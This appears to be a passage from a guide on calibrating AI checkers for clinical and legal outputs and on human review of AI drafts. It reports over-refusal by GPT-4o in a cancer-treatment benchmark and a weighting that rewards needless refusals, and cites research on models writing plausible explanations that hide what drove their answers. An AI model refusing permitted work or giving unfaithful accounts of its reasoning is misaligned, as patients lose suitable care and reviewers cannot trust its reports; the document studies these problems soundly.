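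Expert disagreement is a weak objection to calibrating a checker for plainly wrong treatments, but a strong one for omissions. A hospital can partly answer it by setting a policy on what is required before anyone starts labeling cases. If nobody may approve a certain drug without a recent kidney result, a recommendation without one is faulty, whatever an individual doctor would have done. Where no policy is possible, the hospital can group the disputed cases separately and report recall with and without them, since dropping them would make the checker look better than it is.

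### Weights that reward needless refusals

Severity grades affect a checker's score only through their weights, and badly chosen weights can hide a serious fault. Ashrafi and colleagues score each system out of 100:

| What earns points | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Not approving unsupported treatments | 30 |
| Referring the right cases to a person | 20 |
| Not approving cases that lack essential information | 20 |
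| Not approving the wrong drug for the tumour | 15 |
| Not approving a treatment based on a meaningless genetic finding | 10 |
| Not approving a treatment without necessary caveats | 5 |

A system that labelled every treatment unsupported would get full marks on every row except referrals. It would score 80 points, more than the 76.4 that GPT-4o earned with a simple prompt. Another GPT-4o setup scored 90.9 even though only 55.4% of its labels were correct.

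The researchers measured part of this problem as "over-refusal". Across eight setups of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the models failed to correctly label between 83.3% and 100% of the 60 partially supported treatments. The term is a little misleading because it covers two opposite mistakes. In the most accurate setup, GPT-4o called 29 of the 60 treatments unsupported, which could deny patients a suitable drug. It called the other 31 fully supported, which could let a frail patient start treatment without review. Both models date from 2024 and newer ones may do better, but the score has the same flaw whichever model is tested.

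Ashrafi and colleagues acknowledge that their weights reflect judgements about relative harm. When they raised and lowered each weight by 0.05, the ranking of systems didn't change. This suggests that small disagreements about the weights wouldn't affect the ranking, but none of the weightings they tested penalizes rejecting a good treatment.

A hospital can avoid the flaw by listing needless refusal as an error with its own severity grade, since a patient who goes without a suitable cancer drug is also harmed. It should then try weights that differ by a factor of ten. If the same checker and threshold perform best each time, the value judgement behind the weights makes no practical difference. Otherwise, the people responsible for the patients or clients should choose the weights openly rather than leave the choice to whoever writes the scoring program.

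### Step 2: Build a test set from local cases

A random sample of real outputs shows which errors occur and how often, but it will rarely contain enough of the worst ones to test a checker. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 213 random prescriptions from a Chinese hospital and found faults in 62. Most of the 62 had an inappropriate reason for the drug. None had a clinically significant interaction or a confirmed contraindication, so the study could not test whether its checker would detect either.

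Fault injection, the method behind Ghafouri's study of judge models, fills these gaps. If experts first confirm that the original output is correct, the label of the altered copy is mostly settled in advance. The hospital and the firm could plant errors like these:

| Error | How to plant it |
|---|---|
| Missing kidney check | Take a patient with poor kidney function, change the recommended drug to nitrofurantoin, and delete any mention of the kidneys |
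| Dose error | Multiply or divide the dose by ten |
| Wrong patient | Use another real patient's record number |
| Invented case | Change the volume or page number so that the citation leads nowhere |
| Altered quotation | Replace one or two words with synonyms |
| Misdescribed ruling | Change the claim so that the ruling no longer supports it |
| Wrong authority | Swap in another real case from the same brief |
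| Missing adverse decision | Delete the passage that deals with it |

Incident reports are a good source of ideas for test cases. The Leapfrog Group, which rates US hospitals, has them enter fictitious patients and dangerous drug orders into their live record systems. *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety* explains that the orders come from real incidents in which patients were seriously harmed or died.

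Live testing matters because local settings can change what a checker catches. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) applied Leapfrog's test to Medi-Span, a commercial program for drug warnings. With every alert on, Medi-Span scored 94% and caught all the potentially fatal orders. Hospitals that used it averaged between 61.1% and 68.8% from 2017 to 2019, and in 2018 they caught an average of 81.2% of the potentially fatal orders.

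Two of the researchers work for the company that sells Medi-Span, and it suits the company to attribute the gap to hospitals' settings. The score also covers only dangerous orders, so it doesn't show how many needless warnings the full version would raise. Even so, a vendor's test of its own product is a poor guide to what it will catch after installation.

For the legal task, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson started with 245 federal appeal briefs from 2012 to 2021, before lawyers had modern AI tools. When they invented or renamed a case, they made the same change throughout the brief, so a checker could not find the error just by noticing an inconsistency. A firm can do the same with its own old briefs.

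### Checking the planted faults

A fault planted to test a checker may not be a real fault. Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, and 44% of the attempts failed the researchers' checks, mostly because the fact survived elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. In the original notes, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place.

Verma had three legal analysts label a sample of correct and altered citations. On average, they agreed with the intended labels on 88% of the citations from court opinions and 84% of those from briefs. If one planted fault in eight is not really a fault, even a perfect checker will appear to have a recall of 87.5%. Verma also tried having a language model plant the errors, but it often changed text unrelated to the citation, and simple, controlled edits worked better.

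The outputs assumed to be correct need checking too. While testing their checker, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson found more than ten citation mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs. If a checker correctly flags one of these mistakes, the flag will look like a false alarm.

Another precaution is to test whether the checker reacts to harmless edits. Ghafouri reordered fields or added a trailing zero to a number in 60 correct runs, and the judges hardly reacted. If a checker flags many harmless edits, its recall on planted faults means little, because it may be detecting the editing rather than the faults.

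Even well-made faults are an imperfect substitute for real ones. They cover only errors that someone thought of, and they may be too obvious or too frequent. In the corrupted traces of Zheng and colleagues, about a third of the steps are wrong, which is probably far more than in most real advice. Their severity rules also put 97.3% of the corrupted traces used for testing in the top two of four levels, so the grades barely distinguish the traces.

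The random sample partly tests whether the checker's results on planted errors hold for real ones. If the checker catches 90% of planted dose errors but only 60% of the real ones in the sample, the hospital should also distrust the checker's results for rarer planted errors. Any real error that doesn't fit any entry on the list should go back to step 1.

Before testing begins, the deployer should split the cases into two parts, one for choosing the checker's settings and one for the final test. An original and its altered copy must stay in the same part, and so must all cases from one patient or brief. Otherwise the final test will partly reuse the cases that shaped the settings.

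### Step 3: Measure each type of error

The main result should be a table of recall for each type and grade of error, beside the false-alarm rate. Verma's results on court opinions show why. He replaced the cited case with an unrelated one or with another cited nearby, or changed only the page number. He then gave the models the text at the altered citation and asked whether it supported the claim. The last two columns show the effect of a stricter prompt, which told the models to look for quoted words and not to accept a page merely because it was on the right topic.

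| Model | Unrelated case caught | Nearby case caught | Wrong page caught | False alarms | Wrong page caught, stricter prompt | False alarms, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% | 77.5% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 87.5% | 55.5% | 11.6% | 68.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.9% | 83.2% | 59.2% | 11.9% | 77.9% | 36.4% |
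| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |

A vendor that tested only unrelated cases could advertise 99% recall for any of these models. A wrong page number is a small mistake, but noticing it requires comparing the claim with the text, just as noticing a miscited case does.

Verma concludes that the stricter prompt made the models more suspicious of all citations, not better at telling good ones from bad. That fits the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false-alarm rate rose more than its recall. But it seems to understate the improvement in Claude Opus 4.6, whose recall on wrong pages rose by 15 percentage points while its false-alarm rate rose by one point.

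How many faults does such a table need? Suppose a checker misses a share $m$ of some type of error. The chance that it catches all of $n$ independent faults is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect result:

$$(1-m)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a checker misses none of 300 planted faults, the deployer can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 1%. If it misses none of 30, the upper limit on the miss rate is nearly 10%, and if it misses none of ten, the limit is 26%. The checker in Liu, Ding and colleagues' study caught all 62 faulty prescriptions, but the researchers rightly report that its true recall could be as low as 94.2%.

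This standard is demanding, because even a checker that misses only 0.5% of errors has a 22% chance of catching all 300. If it misses three, the upper limit on its miss rate rises to about 2.6%. It makes sense to plant 300 faults for each of the one or two types of error that could kill a patient or end a claim, and perhaps 100 for each of the others. With 100 faults, a measured recall of 70% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

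A small test may give only a rough estimate of how many serious errors a checker catches. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, planted 91 prescribing errors in 40 invented cases, and experts judged 29 of the errors capable of serious harm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working alone, caught 52% of those 29. With so few serious errors in the test, the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.

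The formula also assumes that the faults are independent. Three hundred copies of the same mistake with the same drug would show little about other drugs. The hospital should spread the faults across drugs, wards and types of patient, and the firm across courts and areas of law.

### Step 4: Set the threshold from costs

A checker should flag an output when the expected cost of letting it through is higher than the expected cost of a needless review. If $p$ is the probability that the output is faulty, this means

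$$p\,C_{\text{miss}}>(1-p)\,C_{\text{alarm}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p>\frac{C_{\text{alarm}}}{C_{\text{alarm}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

A threshold of 50% is right only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If the hospital decides that missing a dangerous prescription is 200 times as bad as making a pharmacist review a correct one, the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%. If missing an error is only 20 times as bad, the threshold is 4.8%. A law firm might decide that failing to flag a main authority that doesn't support the argument is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, which gives 1%, and that missing a wrong page number is 5 times as bad, which gives 17%.

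These are probabilities of error in real use, and a checker's raw score is seldom that. A deployer can convert the scores by sorting the test outputs into bands. If a band contains a share $f$ of the faulty test outputs and a share $g$ of the correct ones, and a share $\pi$ of real outputs are faulty, then an output in that band is faulty with probability

$$p=\frac{\pi f}{\pi f+(1-\pi)g}$$

For example, a test set might have 300 faulty and 300 correct outputs, while only 1% of the service's outputs are faulty in real use. One band of checker scores contains 30 faulty and 30 correct test outputs. Half the test outputs in this band are faulty, but in real use only 1% would be. That is still above the 0.5% threshold, so the checker should flag outputs in this band. Another band contains 6 faulty and 90 correct test outputs. In real use, 0.07% of outputs in that band would be faulty, so the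 checker can let them through.

At these costs, a hospital with no checker would have to review every recommendation, because the 1% error rate is above the 0.5% threshold. The checker is useful because it identifies recommendations the hospital can safely leave unreviewed. If it has 85% recall and a 3% false-alarm rate, about 0.16% of the unflagged recommendations are faulty, which is well below the threshold.

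### Step 5: Allow for rare errors

When errors are rare, most flags are false alarms even if the checker is good. Suppose 100 of 10,000 recommendations are faulty. A checker with 85% recall and a 3% false-alarm rate flags 85 of them, along with 297 of the 9,900 correct ones. Only 85 of the 382 flags, or about 22%, mark faulty recommendations.

The same checker would look far better on a test set with equal numbers of faulty and correct outputs, where 97% of its flags would point to real faults. That share would fall to 60% if 5% of recommendations were faulty, and to less than 3% if 0.1% were. One of Ghafouri's best judges had the same recall and false-alarm rates. She calculates that 25% of its warnings would be real when 1% of runs are faulty, and 63% when 5% are. Her figures differ slightly from those here, probably because of rounding.

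A small error in the estimated false-alarm rate greatly changes the estimated share of flags that mark real faults. If the hospital tests 300 correct recommendations and the checker flags nine, the true false-alarm rate could be between 1.6% and 5.6%. That share would then be between 13% and 35%. The test set therefore needs many correct outputs as well as many faulty ones.

A figure of 22% may still be acceptable, because the pharmacist finds one faulty recommendation in every four or five flags instead of one in every hundred recommendations. But people stop paying attention when too many warnings are false. Ong and colleagues note that doctors override up to 95% of safety alerts from conventional rule-based systems.

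The cost formula leaves out this effect, which can change which threshold is better. The table compares two thresholds for the same 10,000 recommendations and treats each miss as equal to 200 false alarms. The last row assumes that staff wrongly dismiss 10% of the real errors when there are few flags and 40% when there are many.

| | Fewer flags | More flags |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty recommendations flagged | 85 | 95 |
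| Correct recommendations flagged | 297 | 1,188 |
| Total cost if staff act on every real error | 3,297 | 2,188 |
| Total cost if staff dismiss some real errors | 4,997 | 9,788 |

These dismissal rates are guesses. A hospital can measure its own by running a trial, separate from patient care, in which pharmacists review flags with planted faults mixed in.

### Step 6: Change the task or exclude the use

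Sometimes no threshold works. Suppose 0.6% of recommendations omit a vital kidney check, and the checker catches a tenth of these and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. About 0.56% of the unflagged recommendations still omit the check. That is above the 0.5% threshold, so a pharmacist would have to check every patient's kidney result anyway.

The best alternative is often a closed check, which is limited to one narrow question, such as whether the record contains a recent kidney result. Ghafouri's rules and the fact-by-fact review by Fox and colleagues both work this way.

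Ashrafi and colleagues built a rule-based program that verifies the evidence for a cancer treatment, looks for missing information and then assigns a label. It correctly labeled 93% of the partially supported treatments, compared with 17% for the best language model setup. The comparison favors the program because the same team designed both its rules and the official labels. But the rules are explicit, so a doctor can see why the program rejected a treatment.

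A fixed program is even better suited to checking quotations in a brief. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for a claim with a quotation, the quoted words were missing from that page 92% of the time, so an ordinary text search would have flagged most of these errors. In about two-thirds of all its misses, GPT-5 claimed that the page expressly stated something it did not, so a firm shouldn't let the model's explanation overrule a search that fails to find the quotation.

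Other failures require giving the checker more evidence. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave GPT-5 search tools and let it investigate each excerpt in up to 30 steps. It caught 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misdescribed rulings, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, partly because about a fifth of the judgments retrieved in the study had no usable text or no page numbers. Changing the checker's threshold won't supply the missing text or page numbers, but a subscription to a commercial database might.

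Missing evidence causes false alarms too. The test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them and GPT-5 flagged 25%. A firm that works mainly in a court that CourtListener covers poorly would have to measure its false alarms there separately.

If neither a closed check nor better evidence solves the problem, the deployer should exclude that use. The hospital might keep using the tool for most adults but not for children or anyone on dialysis. The firm might rely on the checker for quotations but have a lawyer search for adverse decisions without using the draft. An exclusion works only if the software enforces it or staff can easily tell which cases it covers.

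### Step 7: Know what invalidates the result

A calibration applies to one combination of tool, checker, settings and cases. A new model behind the tool can change how often errors occur. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight successive default ChatGPT models. The share of citations that were invented or had the wrong case name was around 25% for early models, fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, and rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. A checker that catches 85% of such errors with both of the last two models named would miss about 2 per 1,000 citations from GPT-4o and about 10 per 1,000 from GPT-5.1.

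Verma's results show that a new prompt can affect the checker just as much. Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to read more carefully tripled its false-alarm rate, and a vendor might make such a change without telling anyone.

Deployers also need to measure a checker's performance again when they use it on a new population. Ong and colleagues point out that dosing practice varies between regions and institutions, so a checker calibrated at one hospital may flag normal doses at another. A law firm likewise needs new measurements for a new court or area of law.

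A new guideline or statute changes the right answers, so the deployer has to find the affected cases and relabel them before rerunning the test.

Ashrafi and colleagues simulated something similar by removing the evidence on five of the 15 tumour types from their program. Its accuracy on the 165 affected cases fell to 47.9%, mainly because it now reported insufficient information to judge treatments it had previously supported. This is a safe way to fail, so its safety score was still 91.7. A hospital that tracked only this score would not have noticed that the program was failing to recognize good treatments.

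Keeping the test set makes retesting much easier, because a program can quickly rerun every stored case after a change of model or prompt. But if a developer has used the stored cases to improve the checker, the deployer needs new ones.

### What the expert labels cost

Grading severity takes little time. *Assessing the severity of medication administration errors identified in an observational study* (Assunção-Costa, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) used another common scale, which runs from 0 for no harm to 10 for death and needs at least three raters to be reliable. The study grouped 203 errors from a Brazilian hospital into 67 kinds. Four professionals each graded all 67, taking 50 minutes on average. At that speed, three people could grade 300 planted faults in about 11 hours of combined work.

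Confirming that the original outputs are correct takes much longer, because someone has to read the patient's record or the cited judgments. If two pharmacists each spend five minutes on every one of 600 recommendations, this step alone takes 100 hours of work. A small clinic or sole practitioner that finds this a burden could pool cases with similar practices, or use the tool only where closed checks cover the worst errors. A clinic that can't do either has no good basis for using a checker to decide which advice goes unread.

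### Whether better models make this unnecessary

Stronger general models have nearly solved some parts of the problem, such as detecting that a citation leads to an unrelated case, but they still need local calibration because a more capable model isn't always a better checker. In Verma's test, Claude Opus 4.6 caught fewer wrong pages than two smaller Claude models, though it also had the fewest false alarms. GPT-5.4 without reasoning caught fewer than the older GPT-5.

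Liu, Stammbach and Henderson found a similar tradeoff when they ran Claude Opus 4.8 through the coding agent Claude Code. About 76% of its flags were right, compared with 41% for GPT-5, but it caught only 62.8% of the errors, while GPT-5 caught 84.4%. The software around each model may explain part of the difference. A firm that cared mostly about missed errors would choose GPT-5, and one with little time for review would choose Opus, so even a clear improvement in overall score wouldn't be enough to decide which to use.

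A better model behind the tool could eventually remove the need for a checker. If fewer than 0.5% of the tool's recommendations contained a particular dangerous mistake, a hospital that considers one missed mistake as bad as 200 false alarms could reasonably stop reviewing recommendations for it. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, the hospital would need reviewers who reliably notice the mistake to check about 600 randomly chosen recommendations for its own patients and find none that contain it.

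## Doctors, lawyers and patients as the last check

When automatic checks fall short, most deployers ask a professional to read the output before anyone acts on it. That reader is also a checker. Her recall is the share of faulty outputs she corrects or rejects, and her false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs she wrongly changes. If a share $e$ of the outputs is faulty, and every wrong change creates a new fault, the share still faulty after a review with recall $R$ and false-alarm rate $F$ is

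$$e(1-R)+(1-e)F.$$

Suppose 5% of a tool's drafts are faulty, and a reviewer catches a third of those but introduces errors into 1% of the correct ones. After the review, about 4.3% of the drafts are faulty. The 1% is a guess, but doctors caught roughly a third in the clearest test so far.

### What doctors let through

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the replies contained errors, and the doctors could edit every reply before "sending" it. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty replies on average, and only one doctor dealt with all four.

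Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One reply misspelled the name of a drug, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. Only five of the 20 doctors noticed this last error, even though the parent's message described the symptoms.

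At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, but only 35% to 45% sent the faulty replies unedited. Some doctors must therefore have edited the replies but left the error in place. A hospital that treats edits as proof of careful review would count those replies as checked.

Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use. The researchers suggest that the many good drafts made the doctors less vigilant. If so, doctors may do worse in practice, where faulty drafts are probably rarer than four in 18. But no real patient was at risk, so the doctors in the study may have read less carefully than usual. With only four errors, the study can't show which kinds doctors miss most. The published summaries also give no false-alarm rate.

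Doctors also differ in how many of their notes they correct. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British general practitioners who use AI scribes, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of their notes. About 41% corrected nearly every note, and 16% corrected a tenth or fewer. These figures cover only the errors that doctors noticed.

Relying on a scribe may also make a doctor worse at reviewing its notes. A brief from AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, warns that clinicians who rely on scribes may remember less about their patients than if they had written the notes themselves. If a note leaves out an allergy and the clinic keeps no recording, the doctor may have only her memory to check it against.

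### What wrong advice does to a doctor's judgement

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong this bias can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

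| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong, so a hospital can't assume that a senior reviewer will be reliable. But the table compares wrong suggestions with right ones, which may have helped, so it may overstate the harm from wrong suggestions compared with having no suggestion.

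A randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, found the same tendency in doctors who were free to ignore a language model's advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. One group could consult error-free advice from GPT-4o, and the other could consult advice in which the researchers had planted clinically significant errors. About 70% of the doctors in both groups looked at the advice, and the group with the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

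The course did not make the doctors immune to flawed AI advice, though the trial had no untrained group to show whether it helped. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation that did make this comparison. Among 223 healthcare professionals, correct AI advice greatly improved decisions, but incorrect advice made them much less accurate than they were unaided.

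### When assistance reduces errors

In all these experiments, researchers planted errors, often at a higher rate than a good tool would make them. To find out whether a tool helps overall, they have to let doctors use it without planted errors.

Wu and colleagues tested 101 US generalist doctors in April 2026, using cases from their NOHARM benchmark. Each doctor wrote management plans for six cases, two under each of three conditions: no AI, a chat window with GPT-5.4, or any resource the doctor liked. The researchers varied the order of the conditions and scored the 606 plans the same way as the models' answers.

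Doctors did better in both conditions that allowed AI. The gap was larger between plans where the doctor actually used AI and plans where the doctor did not, but that comparison is less reliable because the doctors who chose to use it may have been more skilled or had easier cases. Even with AI, doctors scored below many models working alone.

The chat records, which cover 222 cases and 72 of the doctors, show why. Doctors averaged only 1.8 messages per case and often left good recommendations from GPT-5.4 out of their plans. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' actual plans or the recommendations GPT-5.4 gave them. The score penalizes harmful recommendations, so this result already accounts for the bad advice they would have adopted.

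Biro's doctors missed errors, while Wu's omitted recommendations they should have accepted, which is closer to a false alarm. A hospital that only urges its doctors to be more skeptical may reduce misses but increase false alarms. Wu's trial doesn't justify accepting every recommendation, though, because its cases were non-urgent outpatient questions and its scoring favors comprehensive plans.

Doctors gained less in earlier trials with older models. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 doctors and found no significant improvement from access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) used the same cases but instructed GPT-4 to compare its own analysis with the doctor's and comment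 on the differences. The 70 doctors in that trial averaged 75% with conventional resources and 82% to 85% with the system. The instructions given to a model can therefore matter as much as whether doctors have access to it.

### Results from working clinics

The most encouraging evidence from live care comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, where a model checks the clinician's work rather than the other way around. The tool reads the clinician's notes during the visit and interrupts only when it detects a possible error. Korom and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool.

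A study of two Nigerian clinics suggests that judging care from records can mislead. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (2026), health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. They changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients. Academic doctors who read some of the notes preferred the revised plans. But doctors at the clinics, who examined the same patients without knowing which plan was which, saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. Laboratory tests gave mixed results.

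The simplest explanation is that the model made the plans more complete on paper without making them fit the patient better. Someone who reads only the notes has the same information as the model and may miss the same problems. The Nigerian result doesn't overturn the Nairobi one, because the tools, staff and patients differed, but it means a hospital should have someone examine at least some of the patients before concluding that a tool has improved their care.

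### Lawyers

No published trial seems to have measured how many planted errors lawyers catch in AI-drafted briefs. The nearest evidence is *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025), which randomly assigned law students to do legal tasks with no AI, OpenAI's o1-preview, or Vincent AI, a product that searches legal sources. Both tools improved the quality of the students' work and made them faster on most tasks. Students who used o1-preview also handed in some invented material, while those who used Vincent handed in about as much of it as students without AI.

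The students could check everything before they handed it in, so any errors that remained had passed a human review. But the trial doesn't show how many errors the tools originally made, so nobody can calculate what share the students caught. The students also weren't experienced litigators and didn't face the risk of sanctions.

The Delaware case shows that such risks don't guarantee a careful check. One advantage a lawyer has over a doctor is that the evidence is usually a published document she can open in minutes.

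### Members of the public

A patient who consults a chatbot at home may be the only check on its advice. In February 2026, a team led by the Oxford Internet Institute published a study of this situation. *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* (Flashman, 2026) calls it the largest of its kind. The researchers gave each of 1,298 British adults one of ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to gallstones and more serious conditions. Some could consult a chatbot, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

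When given the scenarios directly, the language models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time and were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, such as whether to call an ambulance. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Still, the result shows that a model's score on complete case descriptions can be a very poor guide to what a patient will conclude from a conversation with it.

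Patients may also lead the model to wrong answers. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* turned 1,273 medical exam questions into conversations with simulated patients. Ordinary conversation hardly changed the accuracy of the six models tested, but accuracy fell markedly when the patient showed a cognitive bias. The size of the drop may differ with real patients.

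Patients know things about their own health that other reviewers often don't. The woman in the kidney example may know that her kidneys are failing, even if nobody gave the model her blood results. But she can catch the error only if someone tells her that whether the drug is suitable depends on how well her kidneys work.

### Why the displayed reasoning may not help

The reasoning trace that a reviewer inspects may not show how the model reached its answer, a problem that researchers call unfaithfulness. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that didn't mention the pattern.

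Something similar could happen in a clinic. A doctor asks whether to start a particular drug, the model recommends it largely because she named it, and the trace gives textbook reasons. If each reason is true, checking them one by one won't reveal that the model would have recommended a different drug if she had named that one. An unfaithful trace is poor evidence that the model considered the alternatives, but it can still be useful because a reviewer can compare its claims with the chart.

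Explanations can also make wrong answers more convincing. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured whether explanations help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. They first had readers judge answers without explanations. This divides the answers into four groups: right or wrong, and judged correctly or incorrectly at that stage. The researchers then calculated how often readers judged each group correctly with the explanation, and averaged the four figures:

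$$v_{\text{bal}}=\tfrac14\,(v_{\text{FP}}+v_{\text{TN}}+v_{\text{FN}}+v_{\text{TP}})$$

For example, $v_{\text{FP}}$ covers wrong answers that readers had accepted without an explanation. A reader who accepts every answer judges both groups of right answers correctly and misjudges both groups of wrong answers, so she scores 0.5, however accurate the model is.

In a small trial with 19 undergraduates and 40 mathematical problems, the explanations didn't help. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without them and 80.9% with them. For the larger experiments, the researchers used language models as readers, because their verdicts agreed moderately well with the students'. The table shows how different rewrites of the explanations changed the score, as a range across the three models that had written the answers:

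| Rewrite | School arithmetic | Competition mathematics | Academic knowledge | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New style, same content | −0.080 to −0.015 | −0.017 to +0.030 | 0 to +0.043 | −0.014 to +0.026 |
| Adds disagreements with the model's other answers | +0.027 to +0.083 | +0.024 to +0.061 | 0 to +0.036 | −0.069 to +0.007 |
| Adds results of an outside fact-check | Not tested | Not tested | +0.045 to +0.086 | +0.026 to +0.069 |

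The new styles, including numbered steps and simpler language, had no consistent benefit. Rewriting the least confident answers to sound unsure usually raised the score by less than 0.02, and hedging every answer worked about as well. A fact-check by a stronger model helped on both sets of factual questions because it gave readers information that the original explanation lacked.

More accurate models also tended to have lower scores, mainly because readers were worse at recognizing their wrong answers. If the same holds in medicine and law, upgrading a tool could reduce its errors but cause reviewers to catch a smaller share of those that remain. The researchers caution that medical and legal questions may pose different challenges, and the gains from outside information were modest. Still, the result fits the kidney example. Showing the doctor her patient's latest kidney result beside the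 recommendation might help her, while a clearer account of why nitrofurantoin suits the bacteria would not.

Medical studies also suggest that explanations do little to protect clinicians from biased AI output. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study in which deliberately biased imaging software lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points, and by about nine when explanations were added. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that model-generated lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. Biased output greatly reduced this benefit, and adding the model's step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

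### Whether human and AI errors add up

According to a summary by Seugling (2026), *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, a 2026 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* argues that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's accumulate instead of cancelling out. In a hypothetical example, a doctor working alone overlooks the kidneys in 20% of relevant cases and a model does so in 10%, independently of each other. If each always catches the other's oversight, the error remains only when both make it, in 2% of cases. If an oversight by either one is enough to spoil the decision, 28% of decisions are spoiled, compared with 20% for the doctor alone.

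The model's errors can also stop being independent of the doctor's. Everett and colleagues had a model analyze cases either before or after the doctor gave a view, and instructed it to work independently both times. In a comparison of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases where the doctor went first, but in only 3% where the model did. The doctor's view had apparently influenced the model. A doctor who treats the model's agreement as a second opinion may therefore be relying on a repetition of her own mistake.

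The counterargument is that disagreement can be useful. *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* suggests that a mismatch between the clinician and the model could prompt a closer look, and that researchers should test the pair together rather than try to perfect the model alone. The NOHARM trial supports this, since the combined plans would have outperformed both the doctors and the model. Wu and colleagues also had models review one another's advice. Review by a model from a different company improved the score by 2.6 points more than self-review did, which suggests that different reviewers make partly different mistakes.

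In trials where doctors used a good model on ordinary test cases, they did better on average than doctors without one, so the errors don't seem to add up overall. The argument that they do is much stronger for cases where the model is wrong, as the mammogram results show. Doctors can therefore improve on average and still make more errors of a particular kind. In Everett and colleagues' trial, consulting the model after giving a first answer improved doctors' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12. The average doesn't show how serious those 12 declines were, which a hospital needs to know.

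### Designs that improve review

There is only weak evidence that asking doctors to form a view before they see the model's answer protects against automation bias. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in overall scores between doctors who saw the model's answer first and those who formed their own view first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9% better, but the model was usually right in these cases, so following it helped. The trial didn't test which order protects doctors better when the model is wrong, which is when they need protection.

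Until someone runs that test, a sensible compromise is to have the doctor record a view but keep it from the model until the model has answered. This should preserve her independent judgement and stop the model from copying her. It takes some time, and staff may skip it. Six of the 43 doctors who were supposed to go first didn't always follow the instructions.

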